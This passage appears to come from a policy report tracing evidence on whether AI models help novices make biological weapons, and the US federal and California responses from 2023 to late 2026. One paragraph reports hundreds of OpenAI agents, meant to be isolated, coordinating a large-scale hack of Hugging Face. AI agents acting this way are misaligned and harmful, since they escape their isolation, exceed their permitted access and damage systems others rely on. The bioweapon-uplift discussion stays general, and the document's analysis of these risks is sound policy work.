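RAND's publications also became more alarming. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments overestimated tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that three models released in 2024 could already guide a motivated user. Their evidence came from their own conversations with the models, with no comparison group and no novices trying to follow the instructions. The paper had different authors from RAND's 2024 report and a design closer to Anthropic's red teaming, so it should not be read as a failed replication of that report. By August 2026 RAND had turned to remedies, and Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) described a new RAND report that set out nine strategies for reducing the risk.

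Laboratory trials are slower and more expensive. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) described tests of GPT-4o that Los Alamos National Laboratory had begun in July 2024. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest published trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no scientific instruction. The staff who assessed their work did not know which group had produced it.

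There were five tasks, and the main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks. The research nonprofit that ran the trial gave the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

| Task | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
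| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Extension task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The bottom row shows that four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without them. This is another null result from a study with low power. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without the models and 40 percent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73 percent to detect a tripling. In an analysis they designed after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, and a very large one is unlikely. People with AI models also did better at 21 of the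 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because some tacit knowledge is easier to pick up by watching than by reading. The models often gave wrong answers on the second core task, and the researchers suggested that novices may not know enough to notice these errors. Models can contribute more when the user's skill is not the limiting factor. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* reported that GPT-5 had made a laboratory protocol 79 times more efficient.

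The trial also gives a reason to be wary of expert judgment about uplift, which Anthropic's 2023 study used in place of a baseline. Subject specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) had predicted core success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, both far too high. The researchers, in contrast, underestimated success on the first core task. They had expected it to be hard without a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded.

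The trial left out some obstacles an attacker would face, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

### Company ratings and the verdict on the forecast

AI companies had to decide how to release their models before these trials were complete. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 22 months after Amodei's testimony, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard for the first time. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the standard's measures to make a model harder to steal and harder to misuse for catastrophic harm. Anthropic called the step precautionary because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic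 scientific training develop such weapons. This is a weaker claim than a finding that the model would help them. The same round of tests suggested that the model was unlikely to help experts to a seriously concerning degree.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 by rating ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate software, as "High" capability in biology. The rating applies to models that could meaningfully help a novice with basic training create a known biological threat. OpenAI also called the decision a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

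Anthropic dropped the tentative wording in 2026. It published the system card, or testing report, for Claude Fable 5 in June, just under three years after the hearing. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) stated that company assessments showed the model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift," meaning capabilities unavailable to the actor elsewhere. The post gave no trial figures and emphasized sophisticated actors and state weapons programs, whereas Amodei had warned that many more people would become capable of an attack. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the less powerful Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons.

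Amodei was roughly right about how fast the models would improve. By 2025 they could beat most specialists on difficult questions and help novices plan better than a search engine could, and by 2026 his company considered the uplift significant. His forecast that models would fill in all the missing pieces for many more people remains unproved. The best laboratory evidence points to a modest benefit for novices, but it comes from tests of models that are now more than a year old, and it doesn't rule out a doubling of novices' success rate.

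Even a large uplift would not translate directly into attacks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey on the wet-lab trial, respondents associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The written forecast also applied only if nobody put appropriate guardrails in place, and companies have since added some. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It loosened the filter in August, but requests in sensitive fields such as virology still go to a less capable model. If no attack occurs, Amodei could have overestimated the danger, or the safeguards could have worked.

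## What Congress and the White House did from late 2023 to 2026

Some members of Congress were already working on AI and biological risk when Amodei testified. On July 18, 2023, a week before the hearing, Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, announced two bills. One would have required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to assess how people might misuse AI to develop biological weapons, and the other would have required it to write a strategy for responding. Neither bill depended on a particular test result, because both were meant to make the government find out how serious the danger was.

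### Bills on testing and screening

The Markey–Budd bills stalled, and so did most of what followed. An appendix to the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) lists dozens of bills on biosecurity and AI. It records whether each one reached a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on sending it forward. The bills closest to Amodei's concerns were these:

| Bill and sponsors | Congress | Main provision | Markup by August 2026 |
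|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (Eshoo, Crenshaw) | 2023–24 | Federal assessment of biological risks from AI | No |
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act (Eshoo) | 2023–24 | Required screening by DNA sellers | No |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (McCormick and others) | 2023–24 and 2025–26 | NIST standards for screening | Yes, in both |
| Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (Romney and others) | 2023–24 | Federal review of frontier models before release | No |
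| Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats (Budd, Markey) | 2025–26 | HHS strategy for AI-related health threats | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal, Blackburn) | 2025–26 | Energy Department evaluation of frontier models | No |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (Cotton, Klobuchar) | 2025–26 | Required screening by DNA sellers | No |

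None of them had received a floor vote. The one that reached markup would have directed NIST to write technical standards but would not have required anything of DNA sellers or AI companies.

Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a broader law on September 8, 2023, about six weeks after they heard Amodei. They proposed an independent body to license developers of the most capable models. Licenses would require testing before release and incident reporting. This matched much of Amodei's second request, but it is poor evidence that he persuaded them, because Blumenthal had already listed licensing and independent testing in his opening remarks at the hearing, and the outline did not single out biology.

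Biology was much more prominent in the next Senate proposal. In April 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King released a framework limited to extreme risks, which they defined as biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. RAND and OpenAI had published their null results less than three months earlier, but those results provided little evidence about future models, and the group went ahead.

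Romney and his colleagues turned the framework into a bill in December 2024. Under the bill, an office in the Commerce Department would have reviewed frontier models before release, using test results that developers had to submit, and could have prohibited a model's deployment. These powers went well beyond the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order. Romney was about to retire, and the bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

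Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Marsha Blackburn, who had also questioned Amodei in 2023, joined them. According to the Belfer Center, the bill would have the Energy Department evaluate models for loss of human control, cyber misuse, theft, vulnerability to jailbreaking, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a category that includes the biological danger Amodei had put first.

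Both this bill and Romney's would have required companies to supply evidence that Congress lacked. A senator could support either bill without believing that the existing laboratory evidence was good, or even because it was poor.

### Trump's orders and the overdue screening policy

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he ended the requirement that companies report their biological test results to the government. He also ended the order's rule on where federally funded researchers could buy synthetic DNA. Executive Order 14292 restored that rule in May 2025 and set a deadline of about August 1 for an updated screening framework, as Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains.

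The new order mainly concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens and may make them more dangerous. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post story carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, connects the dispute over this research to the coronavirus pandemic, which the administration believes began with a leak from a Chinese laboratory. Screening therefore returned largely because of a dispute about a past pandemic. The administration did not need a chatbot test to justify screening, though it soon gave AI as a further reason.

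The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for enforcing the screening requirement and no longer relying on sellers' own assurances. It also proposed that sellers share data to identify malicious customers. For AI models, the plan assigned national security evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests them under voluntary agreements with their developers. The federal government would still see some laboratory evidence, but only from developers that agreed to take part.

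Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed these provisions but advised CAISI against running dozens of biological tests, as the companies do. She argued that this would be hard to sustain and could draw attention to lesser dangers. She wanted CAISI to start with the outcomes that mattered most, above all pandemics, and work back to the capabilities that could cause them.

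The August deadline passed without a new framework. By then the White House had lost most of the people who might have written one. Former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Post that the biosecurity team had as many as 30 people at the end of Biden's term but shrank after Trump returned, and that at times nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity. The administration instead relied on a changing group that included a part-time employee from RAND, two CIA staff members with little expertise in the field, and a junior fellow without a security clearance. The White House did not answer questions about staffing. If the officials' account is right, the White House was poorly equipped to judge even good technical evidence from AI companies.

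### California's law

The link between company test results and law was clearer in California. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test for critical harms, including mass-casualty biological weapons, and exposed them to liability if they failed to take reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement. In June 2025 the group reported that evidence of models contributing to biological and similar weapons risks had grown since its March draft. The group relied partly on the companies' published risk assessments.

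Newsom signed the replacement, SB 53, in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. Large developers must publish their methods for assessing such risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of the results.

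The definition excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is close to 1a3orn's "principle of substitution." It gives a California developer a legal reason to ask what its model provides beyond what is already on the internet, although the law does not require a trial comparing use of the model with use of the internet alone.

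The expert report shows that laboratory evidence was part of the case for SB 53, but not that it was decisive. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, had been seeking a law before the 2025 test results existed. The version that Newsom accepted was also much milder, replacing SB 1047's liability rules with disclosure.

### What witnesses told the House in December 2025

On December 17, 2025, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biosecurity. The subcommittee's chairman, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and physician, asked whether existing safeguards were adequate. By then, Anthropic had reported uplift in its planning trials, but the large wet-lab trial had not been published.

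The published exchanges were mostly about remedies. *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025), a press release from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, excerpts the session. In it, Russ Fulcher of Idaho asks what Congress should do beyond Trump's May order. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins replies that Congress could make synthesis screening mandatory nationwide and ask the White House about its overdue policies. Another witness, a Mr. McKnight, describes software that analyzes DNA samples for signs of genetic engineering, and Dan Crenshaw of Texas asks how AI could help with defense.

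None of these excerpts mentions an uplift study, although Pannu had co-written the 2024 paper that described the Los Alamos tests. The committee chose the excerpts, so they are a better guide to what its leaders wanted to publicize than to the full testimony. Pannu's advice on screening also did not depend on AI uplift.

### Hacking and public warnings in 2026

The administration's attitude to AI testing changed in the spring of 2026. According to the Post, officials embraced the kind of oversight they had previously rejected because a new generation of models could break into computer networks. The resulting Executive Order 14409 mainly addresses that danger. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), from the policy research group Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes the order as a voluntary system built around classified tests of cyber capabilities.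 If the director of the National Security Agency decides that a model has crossed the threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to selected partners. The FAS account includes no equivalent test for biology.

AI companies put more effort into biological safeguards outside their own products. In June 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a letter asking Congress to require synthesis screening. Amodei had not asked for this in 2023. The request had obvious merit, but it was also easy for AI companies to make, because the duty would fall on a different industry.

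Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum behind screening to national security concerns shared by both parties, industry support for binding requirements, and biosecurity incidents. DNA sellers had their own reasons to support a law, since a company already paying for screening benefits when its competitors have to do the same.

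An actual incident led to a much more drastic proposal in July. Hundreds of OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated from one another, coordinated a large-scale hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on July 23 that House members had responded with a bill letting the government restrict or shut down risky models. The bill, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require a way for people to shut down powerful models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. No comparable bill had followed the biological tests, which had not harmed anyone and whose details few members had seen.

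In spring 2026, as Ebola spread in Africa, the White House revived its pandemic office, after earlier removing all of its staff. The Post reported in August, citing a person familiar with the meetings, that OpenAI had briefed the White House and about half a dozen agencies on biological risks. These briefings are the best sign that company evidence was still reaching the executive branch. As in 2023, the public could not see what officials heard.

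Members of Congress voiced the most alarm in September, after Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days. Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and other members proposed a select committee. Coxon described what his colleagues believed about human extinction in general and presented no new test results.

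One senior House Democrat was skeptical, telling Axios anonymously that people who brought extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. Republican leaders were even more skeptical. Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the fears a "hoax." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to advance. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on one with Amy Klobuchar, but they had not released its text.

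Hawley and Blumenthal cited the recent hacking incidents in a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote on their 2025 evaluation bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the letter. The senators wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage that AI agents could do to computer systems, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." They were now citing the inadequacy of company testing as a reason to legislate, although three years earlier they had listened to a company's summary of its own tests without asking for the data.

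The same week, OpenAI endorsed three biology bills, according to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026): the Web of Biological Data Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the SCALE Biology Act. OpenAI said they would help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons. The bills mostly concern research. The first would create a secure portal for biological datasets, the second would standardize that data for use in AI models, and the third would fund measurement science and technical standards for engineering biology. They could help scientists build defenses, but none would require an AI company to test a model or a DNA seller to screen an order.

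OpenAI supported one provision that would bind it directly, a requirement in the FRONTIER Act that leading developers have independent evaluators assess the safety of their models. The House bill, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which could put parts of SB 53 at risk. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks, while Anthropic was among those who feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

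### The screening policy and the laws that passed

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued its replacement screening policy, 15 months after the deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has checked. NIST will also red-team the suppliers and their software.

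Violators of the policy can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It still does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, which was also the main weakness of Biden's version. NIST's work depends on funding that Congress has not yet guaranteed.

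Specialists welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt, who had filled the test tubes for the 2023 White House briefing, hoped suppliers would respond by screening all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use.

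Only Congress could extend screening to every buyer. NTI urged members to combine the Cotton–Klobuchar bill with a House counterpart, H.R. 10197, and aim to enact the legislation early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. As of mid-November 2026, neither bill had become law, and no federal statute required AI companies to test their models for biological risk.

The annual defense authorization bill was another route, because Congress passes one nearly every year and members attach unrelated measures to it. An earlier bill restricted federal purchases from certain Chinese biotechnology companies, but that measure concerned foreign suppliers and genetic data and had little to do with chatbots. The House passed its 2027 bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed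 its own version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Any biological measure in either version still had to get through a full Senate vote and negotiations between the chambers.

Congress did legislate on a different AI harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires online platforms to remove them. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored it, and its supporters could cite people who had already been harmed.
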